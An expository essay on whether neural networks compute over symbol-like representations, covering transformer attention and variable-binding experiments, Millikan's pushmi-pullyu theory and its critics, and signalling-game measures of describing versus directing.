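# Do neural networks compute over symbol-like internal representations, or only carry signals?

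## Background: signals, symbols and the inside of a transformer

A neural network is a computing system made of many simple units joined by weighted links. When text or an image goes in, each layer of units takes on a pattern of activity that depends on the layer before it, and the pattern in the last layer determines the output. A training procedure adjusts the weights automatically, example by example, until the outputs are mostly right, so even the people who build a network generally do not know what the patterns in the middle layers do.

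Those patterns carry information about the input, and they cause the output. Philosophers, cognitive scientists and computer scientists have long disagreed about whether some of them also work like symbols in logic or in a computer program. A symbol such as x can stand for a number, stay in memory, and be used in a calculation that runs the same way whatever the number is. Much of the current evidence comes from the transformer, the type of network behind large language models, which learn to predict text.

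### One program, two accounts

Take a program of four lines:

```
a = 5
c = 7
b = a
print b
```

Suppose a network receives this text and produces "5", which is correct. There are at least two accounts of how it got there.

On the signal account, the text sets off a pattern of activity, which triggers another pattern in the next layer, and so on until the activity at the output makes "5" the most probable continuation. Training has shaped the weights so that inputs like this one lead to outputs like that one, and nothing in between has to be a record of b's value. *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks* (Shea, 2021) describes a basic deep network in roughly these terms. Training gives the network many dispositions to turn particular inputs into particular outputs, and those dispositions are its only memory of the training examples.

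On the symbol account, the third line leads the network to form a temporary link between b and a. At "print b", some mechanism follows the link, finds the value held under a, and copies it to the output. The same mechanism would work if the first line read "a = 9", or if the names were q and z, because no step depends on the value being 5 or the names being a and b.

A correct answer does not show which of these accounts is right. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a small transformer on 17-line programs of this kind, with irrelevant assignments mixed in. For the first 800 training steps, it did little more than guess digits, at about 12% accuracy. Accuracy then jumped to 56%, although the network still had no general way of following a chain of assignments. It relied on shortcuts, mainly "output the number on the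 first line", which often works because the number at the root of a long chain tends to be near the top of the program. Accuracy passed 99.9% only much later in training.

The first-line shortcut gives the right answer, 5, for the program above without any binding. If the last line is changed to "print c", the shortcut still gives 5, but the right answer is 7. Wu and colleagues found that the finished network still used the shortcut for programs whose answer is on the first line, and that the general mechanism overrode the shortcut only where it would have failed. A network with a nearly perfect score can therefore still use the shortcut on some programs instead of following the assignments.

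Philosophers knew a version of this difficulty before transformers existed. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) retells Gareth Evans's example of a toy language with ten names and ten predicates, which together make a hundred possible sentences. One speaker might understand the language through twenty word meanings and a rule for combining them, and another through a hundred separate rules, one for each sentence. The two speakers behave identically on those hundred sentences. Evans proposed teaching the speaker a sentence with a new name, "Fz", and checking whether the speaker then understood "Gz" and "Hz" too. In principle, one could also look inside the speaker. This is mostly impractical with people, but an experimenter with access to a network's weights can read and overwrite any internal state.

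### Signals, symbols, vehicles and contents

A signal is a state that carries information from one part of a system to another and takes effect when it arrives. A symbol is a state that stands for something and that operations can store, retrieve and recombine without depending on what it stands for.

The contrast between signals and symbols owes a good deal to the psychologist C. R. Gallistel. In *Learning and Representation*, Gallistel (2008) writes that signals carry information from one place to another, while symbols carry it forward in time. His example is a computer that controls an industrial process. A sensor produces a voltage proportional to the temperature, a converter turns the voltage into a pattern of bits, and pulses of current carry that pattern to a memory register. The pulses are signals. The bit pattern in the register is a symbol, and it can stay there indefinitely until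 the computer uses it in a calculation. In the nervous system, the signals are electrical spikes, transmitter chemicals and hormones. Gallistel wrote that nobody knew what the symbols might be physically, and that one school of thought doubted there were any.

Gallistel and King's *Memory and the Computational Brain* (2010) argues that brains must contain a read/write memory. In their account, a stored symbol has two parts, one that carries the information and an address that the system uses to access it. The address of a value can then serve as the symbol for the variable that has the value. Since a memory can hold addresses as well as values, one way to carry out "b = a" is to store the address of a's value under b.

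Lasting through time is not enough to make a state a symbol in the sense defined above. A network's weights retain information from training, but on Shea's account that information shows up only in how the network transforms its next input. He also discusses the LSTM, an older kind of network that explicitly stores a temporary memory of what it has recently processed. It treats that memory as one more input to a mapping that training has fitted to particular cases. So a system can store information and still lack operations that work the same way on whatever it stores.

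The vehicle of a representation is the physical or numerical state that does the representing, and the content is what it represents. The characters "5" and "V" are different vehicles with the same content, the number five. Inside a network, Shea takes the vehicles to be patterns of activation spread across a layer, rather than the activity of single units. The level matters because transformers run on ordinary computer chips, whose registers are full of symbols by Gallistel's standard, even when the network has learned nothing except the first-line shortcut. The dispute is about the activation patterns. A further question is why such a pattern has any content at all, and why it has that content and not another. The philosopher Ruth Millikan's theory of signs is one answer.

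The dispute goes back to the 1980s, when connectionist researchers offered neural networks as models of the mind that needed no symbols or rules. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn replied in 1988 that such networks either could not explain how people recombine ideas or would just be implementing symbol systems. The argument faded, then returned with large language models. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue that networks now do well enough on the classic behavioural criteria to undermine the old case for symbols in the human mind, and they want researchers to examine the mechanisms. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) sort the current positions into eliminativism (theories of cognition can drop symbols), implementationalism (a network that behaves like a symbol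 system must contain one) and limitivism (networks approximate symbol systems without exactly being them). They favour limitivism, partly because when they edited the internal states of GPT-OSS, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, its behaviour changed as a symbolic description predicted about 90% of the time. That rate is high enough to show that the symbolic structure matters, but too low for an exact symbol system.

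### How a transformer works

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. Millière (2025) explains in *Transformers* that earlier recurrent networks processed a text one word at a time and had to compress everything so far into a single state. A transformer keeps a separate state for every position in the text. In the four-line program, the vector at the "5" on the first line is therefore still available when the network gets to the last line. The version described here, which most language models use, predicts what comes next in a text.

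A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters: "a", "=", "5", a line break, "c", and so on. A learned table then gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. The list has 512 entries in the original transformer and in the network of Wu and colleagues, and can have tens of thousands in large models. Because the table gives both occurrences of "b" the same vector, the network also needs information about position. Vaswani and colleagues supplied it by adding to each token's vector a second vector that depends only on the token's position.

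From there on, the vector at each position is a running total. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call it the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each layer takes its input from the stream by multiplying the vector by a learned matrix, which picks out some directions and ignores others, and adds its result back in. What a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel that carries information between layers, which fits signals, and they compare its dimensions to memory, which fits symbols. The architecture allows the stream to be used in both ways.

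Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network. Attention moves information between positions, and it is the part that matters most for the question of symbols. An attention head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. In the gloss that Russin and colleagues give, the query corresponds to the information needed at a position, the key to the information available there, and the value to the content that will travel if a query and a key match. Stacking the queries, keys and values for all positions into matrices Q, K and V gives the attention formula, here with the mask written in, as in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning:

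$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}+M\right)V$$

- $QK^{\top}$ contains a score for every pair of positions, the dot product of one position's query with the other's key. The score is high when the two vectors point in similar directions.
- $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores at a reasonable size, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a query or key. If the entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance $d_k$. With 64 entries the scores would have a standard deviation of 8, and dividing by 8 brings it back to 1. Without this step, large scores could push nearly all the weight onto one position early in training, which leaves the training procedure with very small gradients to learn from.
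- $M$ is the causal mask. It adds 0 to the score when the source is at or before the current position and minus infinity when the source comes later, so that later positions get no weight.
- The softmax exponentiates the scores for each position and divides them by their sum, which turns them into positive weights that add up to 1.
- Multiplying by $V$ averages the values using those weights.

Suppose that at the last position of the program, a head's scaled scores are 4 for the "5" on the first line, 1 for the "7" on the second, and very low for everything else. The softmax turns these into weights of about 0.95 and 0.05, so the head outputs 95% of the value vector from "5" plus 5% of the one from "7". *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) calls attention a "soft dictionary lookup" because it blends entries in this way, whereas an ordinary dictionary would return only one.

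Because of the mask, the vector at the "5" on the program's first line cannot contain anything about the third line. The model can therefore connect b to a only at the third line or later.

A layer has several parallel heads, eight in the original design, each with its own matrices, and all of them add their outputs to the residual stream. The feed-forward network then processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function (the original sets negative numbers to zero), multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the result to the stream. It cannot bring in information from other positions, so only attention can move the 5 from the first line to the last. After the final layer, one more matrix and a softmax convert the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. If the model gets the example right, "5"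 has the highest probability. To write longer text, the system appends the chosen token and runs the network again.

Attention's keys, which are matched against queries, look a lot like addresses, and the values it moves look like stored contents. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head takes information from is separable from what information it takes, and Griffiths and colleagues say that transformers can be viewed as implementing the memory addressing on which symbolic computing relies. This resemblance doesn't establish that transformers compute over symbols, because the attention formula holds equally for a network with random weights. The first-line shortcut also runs through attention. In programs where the answer was on the first line, Wu and colleagues saw the number move to the end of the program in one of the earliest layers, without passing through the variables in between.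 Attention makes it possible to look things up by name, but it takes experiments on a trained network to show whether that network does so.

### Why the difference matters for interpretability

Interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's internal states what it is computing. Suppose a researcher finds a pattern at the last position of the program that is present whenever the answer is 5, and that overwriting the pattern changes the output. The pattern could be a statement, "b has the value 5", an instruction, "print 5", or neither, just a link in a causal chain that runs through that position. All three readings predict the same output for this program. If the last line were "print b + 1", a record that b is 5 would still be correct and useful, but an instruction to print 5 would be a mistake. The same ambiguity arises when someone finds a pattern that accompanies false answers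 in a language model. The pattern could record that the answer is false or push the model towards giving it, and a monitoring tool built on one reading could fail badly if the other is right.

McCoy and colleagues point out that every analysis starts from an assumption about what a network's basic units are, and that the analysis will fail if that assumption is wrong. A tool that only lists which items are active at a given point would return a, c, 5 and 7 for the first two lines of the program, and would return the same list if the lines read "a = 7" and "c = 5". If the network keeps track of which value goes with which name, a method that looks for items one at a time will miss that information.

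## Millikan on signs that describe, direct or do both

Suppose a list reads "eggs, milk, flour". If it is a shopping list and the shopper comes home without milk, the shopper has made a mistake. If it is an inventory of the shopper's bag and the bag contains no milk, the list is wrong. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe drew this contrast in 1957, and philosophers call it a difference in direction of fit. Millikan (1995) starts from it in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*. An inventory is a descriptive representation because it is supposed to fit the world, while a shopping list is directive because the world is supposed to end up fitting the list.

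The writing is the same in both cases, so one can tell which kind of list it is only by knowing how people use it. The researcher who cannot tell "b has the value 5" from "print 5" is in a similar position, but has no shopper to ask. Millikan's theory helps because it explains how signs describe and direct without assuming that anyone understands them. She also argues that some signs do both at once, and calls these pushmi-pullyu representations, after the animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories that has a head at each end.

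### Functions, producers and consumers

A theory of representation has to explain how a sign can be wrong. A sign can't mean whatever caused it, because then an alarm would mean whatever set it off, and a false alarm would be impossible.

Millikan's solution is to treat error as a kind of malfunction. Her notion of a proper function generalises the biological notion of function. Roughly, a thing's proper function is what earlier things of its type did that explains why the type still exists. Kidneys exist today because earlier kidneys filtered waste from the blood, so filtering waste is their proper function. A kidney that can't filter still has that function but fails to perform it.

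A trait's function need not be what it usually does. The eyeblink reflex may fire needlessly many times for each time it keeps something out of the eye, but animals have the reflex because of those rare successes. So counting how often a state accompanies some condition is not enough to determine what the state represents.

New things can have functions too. A mechanism in a chameleon's skin rearranges pigment to match the background, and the colouring it produces on a particular branch has the function of hiding the animal, even if no chameleon has ever been exactly that colour. Millikan says that someone's desire to climb Mount Everest backward likewise has proper functions, because the mechanisms that form and use desires have them. This matters for neural networks, which constantly produce new activation patterns, although whether training gives those patterns functions at all is a separate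 question.

On this theory, one mechanism, the producer, makes a sign, and another, the consumer, uses it. Selection has shaped the two to work together, and they may be in different animals or in the same one. Artiga's *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (2014), a critique of Millikan's view, gives an example in which both are in the same animal. Red-backed salamanders have an internal mechanism that responds to certain odours, which usually come from predators, especially garter snakes. This mechanism puts the salamander into a state that makes another mechanism reduce foraging.

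Although the odour causes the state, the state represents a nearby predator. Foraging less helped earlier salamanders when a predator was near, but otherwise they only missed meals. An explanation of how the consumer succeeded at its job in the past therefore has to mention the predator, so the content is something like "there is a predator around". If the odour drifts in from an empty burrow, the state is false, even though the producer has responded to the odour in the usual way.

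Millikan calls this sort of explanation a Normal explanation, capitalizing the word to distinguish it from what is statistically normal. Artiga specifies the least detailed Normal explanation, because a complete one would also include gravity and many other things that nobody thinks the salamander represents.

This makes a sign's content depend on its use. In Millikan's words, there is "no such thing as content without mood or attitude", so one cannot first read the content off the vehicle and then ask whether the sign describes that content or directs it. The grocery list has the same content in both uses, which is eggs, milk and flour in the bag, but other signs with two uses can have a different content relative to each.

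### The two definitions

Millikan calls a representation directive when one of its proper functions is to guide the mechanisms that use it so "that they produce its satisfaction condition", the state of affairs that would count as carrying out the sign. Her main examples are desires, inside the head, and imperative sentences, outside it. Desires are directive even if most go unfulfilled and some, like the desire to square the circle, never could be fulfilled. They exist because they moved people often enough to bring about what they desired, and that history determines their function.

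For Millikan, a sign is descriptive because its truth condition is one "to which it adapts its interpreters or users" as they carry out their own proper functions. The condition must hold for a user properly guided by the sign to succeed as designed rather than by luck. Millikan explicitly rejects defining a descriptive representation as one whose function is to describe, which would mirror the definition of a directive one.

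Her example is the belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet. The belief may help someone stay dry, or help them work out whether Susan has returned the umbrella. These uses are very different, but neither can succeed in the proper way unless there is an umbrella in the closet, and this shared requirement is the belief's truth condition.

The first definition concerns what a sign is supposed to bring about, and the second concerns what must already be true for the sign's user to succeed. One sign can meet both definitions.

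### The hen and the bee

When a hen finds food, she makes a particular call, and her chicks come to her and eat. Millikan assumes that this is the only effect on chicks for which selection has preserved the call. The call is then directive, with a content roughly like "come here now and eat". It is also descriptive, with a content like "here's food now", because running to the hen feeds a chick only if there is food where she is calling.

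The two contents differ because they come from different parts of the explanation. The directive content is the result that the call is supposed to have, and the descriptive content is the circumstance that makes that result possible. The description can also be true while the directive goes unfulfilled, as when the food is there but a fence keeps the chicks away.

A more sophisticated animal might respond to the hen's food call by forming the belief that there is food over there, retrieving its desire to eat, inferring that it should go over there, and then going. Millikan assumes that chicks skip these steps and that the call connects directly with action, so that "where the hen finds food, there the chick will go". The food's location determines where the call comes from, which determines where the chick runs. The chick never combines a separate record of the facts with a separate record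 of its goals.

Millikan says that these are assumptions, although she thinks they are reasonable. If chicks stored the information about food and used it later for other purposes, the call would no longer be a clear example. Whether a sign is pushmi-pullyu is therefore partly an empirical question about the animal that receives it.

Honeybee dances are a more vivid example because the sign itself varies more. A worker that has found nectar returns to the hive and dances in a figure of eight, with details that vary with the nectar's distance and its direction relative to the sun. Artiga gives a simplified version with invented distances, in which one dance sends bees 800 metres towards the sun and another sends them 200 metres with the sun on their left. The first dance describes nectar as 800 metres away in the direction of the sun, and it directs the other bees to fly there and gather it.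 A change in the dance changes both what it describes and what it directs the bees to do.

Millikan cites evidence from Gallistel that bees have an internal map, and that the dance first causes a bee to mark the nectar's location on it. She argues that the mark is still a pushmi-pullyu representation, as is the dance that produces it, if the bee only ever uses the mark to fly to the place and collect nectar. Storing a sign doesn't make it a pure description unless the animal can use it for more than one thing.

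A footnote in the same paper cites Gallistel as saying that a bee does not respond to a dance if it indicates nectar at a spot where the bee's past experience puts a large body of water. Something in the bee apparently checks the dance against what the bee already knows. This falls well short of reasoning from beliefs and desires, since a simple filter could do it, but the dance leads to flight less directly than the call leads to the chick's response.

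### Why the sign is not a conjunction

Millikan's central claim is that the hen's call is more than a combination of two signs, "there's food here" and "come and eat".

An animal with purely descriptive and purely directive signs needs some way to combine them to arrive at an action, which philosophers call practical inference. The fact that there is food by the hen leads to behaviour only if the animal also has a goal, such as eating, and that goal leads to behaviour only if the animal also has a fact about where the food is. Pure signs of either kind are therefore useless to an animal that can't make practical inferences.

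A pushmi-pullyu sign needs no such capacity, which is why Millikan considers it more primitive than the pure forms, not a compound of them. She expects it to have evolved first. Organisms often become more complex when a structure that served several purposes divides into specialised ones, and on her account beliefs, which are dedicated to facts, and desires, which are dedicated to goals, came later. This added flexibility, because pure descriptions let an animal keep information it has no immediate use for, and pure directives let it have a goal it does not yet know how to reach.

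The hen's call has content and can be false, yet it takes effect on arrival, as a signal does. So having content is not enough to make a state a symbol. In the four-line program, a pattern that varied with b's value and directly drove the output of that value would resemble the hen's call in both respects.

### Intentions, peas and adjourned meetings

Millikan thinks human intentions, like some representations in simple animals, are probably pushmi-pullyu representations. An intention to go to the dentist on Tuesday directs the person to go. It also describes what they will do on Tuesday, so they can plan around the appointment and not agree to meet someone for lunch. Millikan suggests that a single inner representation both directs and describes, whereas the usual view is that an intention somehow involves both a desire-like state and a belief that one will do the thing. The brain already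 represents what the person is definitely going to do, so a duplicate for planning would waste space.

Millikan points out that intentions differ from the hen's call in two ways. An intention's descriptive and directive contents are the same, since what the person is to do is also what the person will do. The dependence is also reversed, in that the call makes behaviour vary with the environment, whereas an intention makes a person's picture of the future vary with that person's goals.

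Her best-known example from language is a parent telling a child, "We don't eat peas with our fingers." The sentence describes how people in the family or society behave, and it also gets the child to behave that way. Millikan insists that both effects belong to the declarative form's conventional function, since English speakers keep using it this way because it has both. In her view, the child doesn't have to infer the instruction from a literal description. An officer's "You will report to the CO at 6 am sharp" works similarly. When all goes well, it directly gives the soldier an intention, without the soldier first forming a desire and then deciding.

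A chairperson's "The meeting is adjourned" is a more complicated case. Suppose the chair says this at the proper time, but nobody pays attention and the members debate three more motions. Millikan separates two truth conditions. The first is that the right person has made the conventional move in the right circumstances. This condition is met, so the meeting really is adjourned. The second is that proceedings actually end, because the sentence is supposed to give the members correct expectations about what will happen. The sentence also has a directive condition, which is likewise that proceedings end. Since the debate continues, neither of these is met. This accounts for the feeling that the sentence guarantees its own truth and yet was somehow not true.

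### Does the theory make every sign a pushmi-pullyu?

With bird calls, intentions, table manners and meetings all on the list, one might wonder what is left off it. Artiga argues that on Millikan's theory nothing can be. The argument has four premises, which in slightly simplified form are:

1. Every representation stands between a producer and a consumer. The producer's function is to help the consumer by making the sign when some state of affairs S obtains.
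2. For every such sign, (a) S appears in the least detailed Normal explanation of how the consumer did its job, and (b) the sign is supposed to make the consumer produce some effect, or set of effects, E.
3. If 2a holds of a sign, the sign describes S.
4. If 2b holds of a sign, the sign directs the consumer to produce E.

It follows that every representation both describes and directs. Because the premises are about what a representation is, this is necessarily true, so a pure belief or a pure desire would be impossible.

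That would be awkward for Millikan, who wants human beliefs and desires to be pure. Artiga thinks it also removes the main reason for believing in pushmi-pullyu signs, which is that they seemed to explain where purely directive signs come from. On that explanation, signs with two contents came first, and evolution then separated the contents. If the theory rules out pure signs, it can't explain their origin. One might as well accept what Artiga calls the Simple Account, on which simple signs only describe.

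A defender of Millikan could reply that only signs with a fixed response are directive. The philosopher David Papineau has held that a state loses its imperative content once it is no longer tied to specific behaviours. Millikan made a similar remark in 2004 about representations that are not dedicated to purposes settled in advance. The umbrella belief would then be purely descriptive, because it can be used in so many ways.

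Artiga replies with the example of beavers, which slap the water with their tails when danger approaches. Suppose that when other beavers hear the slap, some hide, some run, some go to protect the burrow, and some stop to reflect. The slap still represents danger, because danger is what made all of these responses useful. But to identify danger as the common requirement, a theorist must first settle which responses count. The slap therefore has a set of effects it is supposed to have, so 2b is true after all. Artiga adds that Millikan treats visual perception as pushmi-pullyu, even though a perceiver can respond to a scene in countless ways. Her reason is that seeing how one's surroundings are laid out is also seeing ways to move through them.

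Another possible reply is to restrict the claim to basic signs. Artiga objects that this restriction needs an objective property that separates basic signs from the rest and explains why their content differs in kind. Such a property is hard to find if the sentence about peas is supposed to be in the same group as the hen's call.

In 2023, Millikan replied to Artiga's paper with a nine-page comment in the same journal, *Erkenntnis* (Millikan, *Curriculum Vitae*, 2024). She had noticed that other writers were treating Artiga's argument as definitive. She answered that the argument rests on misunderstandings of her position and leaves out central features of her theory that are incompatible with its conclusion.

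Millikan's 1995 definitions suggest that she and Artiga disagree over premise 4, and probably not over premise 2b. Artiga seems right that even a very flexible sign has some set of effects that it is supposed to help produce. Premise 4 is much more doubtful, because it counts any effect that the sign is supposed to have, whereas Millikan's definition requires a directive sign to guide its users towards its own satisfaction condition. The umbrella belief helps its owner stay dry on one day and draw a conclusion about Susan on another. Someone could collect all such effects into a set, but the owner's desires, not the belief, select among them. If the set were a directive content, it would hardly be an instruction, since it would amount to something like "do whatever an umbrella in the closet makes sensible, given what you want".

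In her 1995 paper, Millikan assumes the notion of a satisfaction condition without deriving it, so Artiga can fairly reply by asking what determines a directive sign's satisfaction condition if not the effect the sign is supposed to have.

The other half of the conclusion, that every directive sign also describes, depends mostly on premise 1. If a representation is by definition something that a producer makes when S obtains, then every representation describes, and the argument doesn't need pushmi-pullyu signs to establish this. But on Millikan's account, the system that makes desires has the job of producing ones whose fulfilment would benefit the organism, and this does not require each desire to correspond to some present state of affairs.

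Artiga also argues that any consumer of a sign can succeed only in certain circumstances, so the sign will describe those circumstances. But someone who obeys the order "close the door" needs a clear path to the door, and it would be strange to say that the order describes the path as clear. Millikan's definition mentions a condition to which the sign adapts its user. On a natural reading, the sign has to vary with that condition, as the place of the hen's call varies with the place of the food. The order does not vary with the state of the path. Purely directive signs therefore remain possible unless a theorist drops this requirement, in which case every sign also describes something.

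### Keeping the notion without the theory

In 2020 the philosopher M. Bauer offered another defence of pushmi-pullyu representations, arguing that the reasons for believing in them come from the need to explain how organisms adjust their behaviour to a changing environment without any inference in between. Those reasons do not depend on Millikan's theory of content or any other. Bauer concluded that if the notion really conflicts with Millikan's theory, that counts against the theory.

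Bauer also gave a clearer test for the claim that the sign is not a conjunction. Anyone who can reason can take A alone from "A and B" and use it as a premise, for instance with "if A, then C". If an organism can likewise isolate the descriptive part of one of its inner signs and use it elsewhere, that sign is a conjunction. The organism cannot detach the parts of a pushmi-pullyu representation in this way, although the sign as a whole may still play some role in inference.

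This keeps the notion but narrows it greatly. Bauer saw a clear role for pushmi-pullyu representations in very simple organisms, and little or none in the signals of complex animals, in perceived possibilities for action, or in human thought and language. Intentions, for example, can serve as premises. The person with the dentist's appointment reasons from "I'll be at the dentist on Tuesday" to the conclusion that lunch on Tuesday is out. Millikan could respond that the descriptive and directive contents coincide here, so there are no separate parts to detach and the person simply uses one representation twice. Even so, a representation available for open-ended planning is very different from a call that sends a chick running. Bauer went further and suggested that pushmi-pullyu signs may be only borderline cases of representation, because they involve no inference.

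Both disputes affect what it would mean to call a neural network's representations pushmi-pullyu. In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory argues that word embeddings, the vectors that an algorithm learns for individual words, are pushmi-pullyu representations that describe the contexts in which words appear. If Artiga is right about Millikan's theory, every representation would count as pushmi-pullyu, so the classification would not distinguish embeddings from other representations. On Bauer's test, the classification would be a substantial claim that nothing downstream in the system can use the information about contexts apart from the embedding's normal effect.

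## Tests that separate describing, directing and mere triggering

Bauer's test for pushmi-pullyu signs has a yes-or-no answer, because an organism either can or can't use the descriptive part of a sign separately. Game theorists have tried a more graded approach, using very simple models of communication to calculate how closely a signal depends on the world and how closely behaviour depends on the signal. They assume in these models that the signal means something. Philosophers of neuroscience have asked when a state does mean something and when it merely causes whatever happens next.

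### Lewis's signalling game

The philosopher David Lewis introduced the basic model in *Convention* (1969). Planer and Godfrey-Smith write in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination* (2020) that Lewis wanted to defend the idea that meanings are conventions against Quine's attack, and that he started with simple codes such as Paul Revere's lanterns, "one if by land, two if by sea".

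The game has a sender and a receiver. The sender sees the state of the world but can only send a signal. The receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. The smallest version has two states, two signals and two acts. Both players get a payoff of 1 if the receiver does A1 in state S1 or A2 in state S2, and 0 otherwise.

The sender has four possible rules for turning states into signals, and the receiver has four for turning signals into acts. Only two of the sixteen combinations always succeed. In one, the sender uses M1 for S1 and M2 for S2, and the receiver responds to M1 with A1 and to M2 with A2. The other is the same with the signals swapped. Lewis called these two combinations signalling systems. Each is stable because neither player can change rules alone without doing worse, even though the other system would work equally well.

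Lewis assumed rational players, but Brian Skyrms later replaced rational choice with natural selection or simple learning. *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives* (Chen, 2025) describes a version of the learning model that uses urns. The sender has an urn for each state, containing one ball for each signal, and the receiver has an urn for each signal, containing one ball for each act. The sender draws a ball from the urn for the current state and sends the matching signal. The receiver then draws from the urn for that signal and performs the matching act. If they succeed, each adds another ball of the kind just drawn. Repeating this can lead to a signalling system, although neither player needs to understand anything. We can therefore treat two parts of a neural network as sender and receiver, with training in place of the urns.

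### Who has to deliberate

In a signalling system, signal M1 always occurs with state S1 and always leads to act A1, so "it's S1" and "do A1" are equally good translations of M1. Lewis chose between them by asking whether the sender or the receiver has to deliberate. A signal is indicative (descriptive) if the sender only reports the state and the receiver has to work out what to do. It is imperative (directive) if the sender works out what to do and the receiver only does it. If both descriptions fit, the signal is neutral.

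In *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives*, Huttegger (2007) let each player in the game also choose whether to deliberate. In S1, the players succeed only if the sender deliberates and the receiver does A1 without deliberating. In S2, they succeed only if the sender doesn't deliberate and the receiver does A2 after deliberating. Chen illustrates S1 with a predator in the air, which will catch a receiver that stops to think. In S2, the predator is nearby but poses no immediate threat, so the receiver has time to find a tall, sturdy tree. When both players play optimally, the signal for S1 is imperative and the signal for S2 is indicative.

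Some animal calls make more sense on this reading. California ground squirrels seem to have one alarm call for aerial predators and another for ground predators, but they sometimes give the aerial call for a ground predator that is close and the ground call for an aerial predator that is far away. Huttegger suggests that the aerial call is an imperative for urgent cases, and the ground call is an indicative for when there is time to decide.

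The test is hard to apply to a neural network. Huttegger counts any mechanism that processes information and eventually leads to an output as deliberation, and every layer of a network does that. Most of the processing comes after a pattern in an early layer and before a pattern near the output, so the test would tend to count early patterns as descriptions and late ones as instructions, whatever the network was doing. Chen also reports an objection from linguistics, that field linguists don't find out whether a sentence is an order by checking whether the speaker or listener deliberated.

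The philosopher Kevin Zollman objected that Huttegger's signals still give complete information about both the state and the act. A pure report should give information only about the state, and a pure order only about the act. Making this objection precise requires a way to measure the information.

### Bits about the state and bits about the act

Skyrms measures the information that a signal M carries about a state S by how much it changes the probability of S:

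$$\log_2\frac{P(S\mid M)}{P(S)}$$

The result is positive if the signal makes the state more likely, negative if it makes the state less likely, and minus infinity if it rules the state out. Putting an act A in place of S gives the information that the signal carries about what the receiver will do:

$$\log_2\frac{P(A\mid M)}{P(A)}$$

Suppose the two states are equally likely and both players follow the signalling system perfectly. S1 has a probability of 1/2 before the signal and 1 after M1. The ratio is 2 and its base-2 logarithm is 1, so M1 carries 1 bit about the state. The same calculation for A1 shows that M1 also carries 1 bit about the act.

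Now suppose that the receiver follows the signal only 75% of the time and otherwise does the other act. The sender hasn't changed, so M1 still carries 1 bit about the state. After M1, however, A1 has a probability of 0.75 and A2 has a probability of 0.25, whereas each had a probability of 0.5 before. The logarithms are 0.585 and −1. Weighting each by the probability of its act after the signal gives the average information about the act:

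$$0.75\times 0.585+0.25\times(-1)\approx 0.19\ \text{bits}$$

If the receiver is reliable and the sender makes the mistakes, the two figures change places.

| | Bits about the state | Bits about the act |
|---|---|---|
| Both players reliable | 1 | 1 |
| Receiver follows the signal 75% of the time | 1 | 0.19 |
| Sender picks the right signal 75% of the time | 0.19 | 1 |

These figures measure reliability on each side, which is not quite the same as measuring describing and directing, because orders are still orders rather than reports even when soldiers ignore a quarter of them.

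Zollman's own model produces an imbalance without any mistakes by adding a second receiver. In S1 the first receiver should do A1 and the second A2, and in S2 the other way round. The sender can send them different signals. In one stable arrangement, the sender tells both receivers which state it is. M1 then carries 1 bit about the state, but averaged over the two receivers it carries nothing about the act, because one responds with A1 and the other with A2. In another stable arrangement, M1 means "do A1" to whichever receiver gets it. The sender sends it to the first receiver in S1 and to the second in S2, so it carries 1 bit about the act and, taken by itself, nothing about the state.

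In the reporting arrangement, each receiver still responds to M1 in a fixed way. M1 counts as a report because different receivers do different things with it, much as Millikan's umbrella belief leads to different actions when combined with different desires.

This suggests a way to separate "b has the value 5" from "print 5" in the four-line program. Suppose that all ten digits are equally likely, every program ends in "print b" and the network is always right. A pattern that perfectly tracks b's value then carries log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, about both the value and the output. The formula gives the same result for both readings because value and output always go together. Varying the task separates the readings. If half the programs instead end in "print b + 1", with 9 + 1 giving 0, each value has two possible outputs. A pattern that records b's value still carries 3.32 bits about the value,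 but only 2.32 about the output. A pattern that directs the output carries 3.32 bits about the output and 2.32 about the value.

Chen points out that in Zollman's game the stable arrangements contain either reports or orders, never both, and that the signals have no parts. English can use the same words for a report and an order, as in "the door is closed" and "close the door", and mark the difference with grammar. Chen's own game has signals with two parts. The sender sees two features of the world, A and B, and the receiver sees a third, C. Feature A determines whether C matters. When C matters, the receiver has to combine it with B to choose the right act. Otherwise, B is enough. In the arrangements Chen focuses on, one part of the signal gives B and the other marks whether B is enough to act on. Chen treats the mark for "enough" as imperative and the mark for "check C first" as indicative.

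The imperative signals in this game carry complete information about B as well as about the act, so they are not pure orders and look more like the hen's food call. When simulated players learned to play perfectly, only about a third of the resulting codes had parts that each kept a stable meaning. In the others, what a part conveyed depended on the part next to it. In one of these, the same second part goes with one value of B next to one mark and with the opposite value next to the other. Both kinds of code score equally well, so perfect performance is no evidence that a signal has reusable parts.

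### When a signal is false

Skyrms's measure can't count a false alarm as an error, a problem Millikan solves by treating error as malfunction. Birch argues in *Propositional content in signalling systems* that Skyrms's account, like earlier ones based on information, can't accommodate misrepresentation. The measure also doesn't depend on whether the signals are useful. Even if the receiver did the worst possible thing in every state, each signal would carry as much information about the state as in a perfect signalling system.

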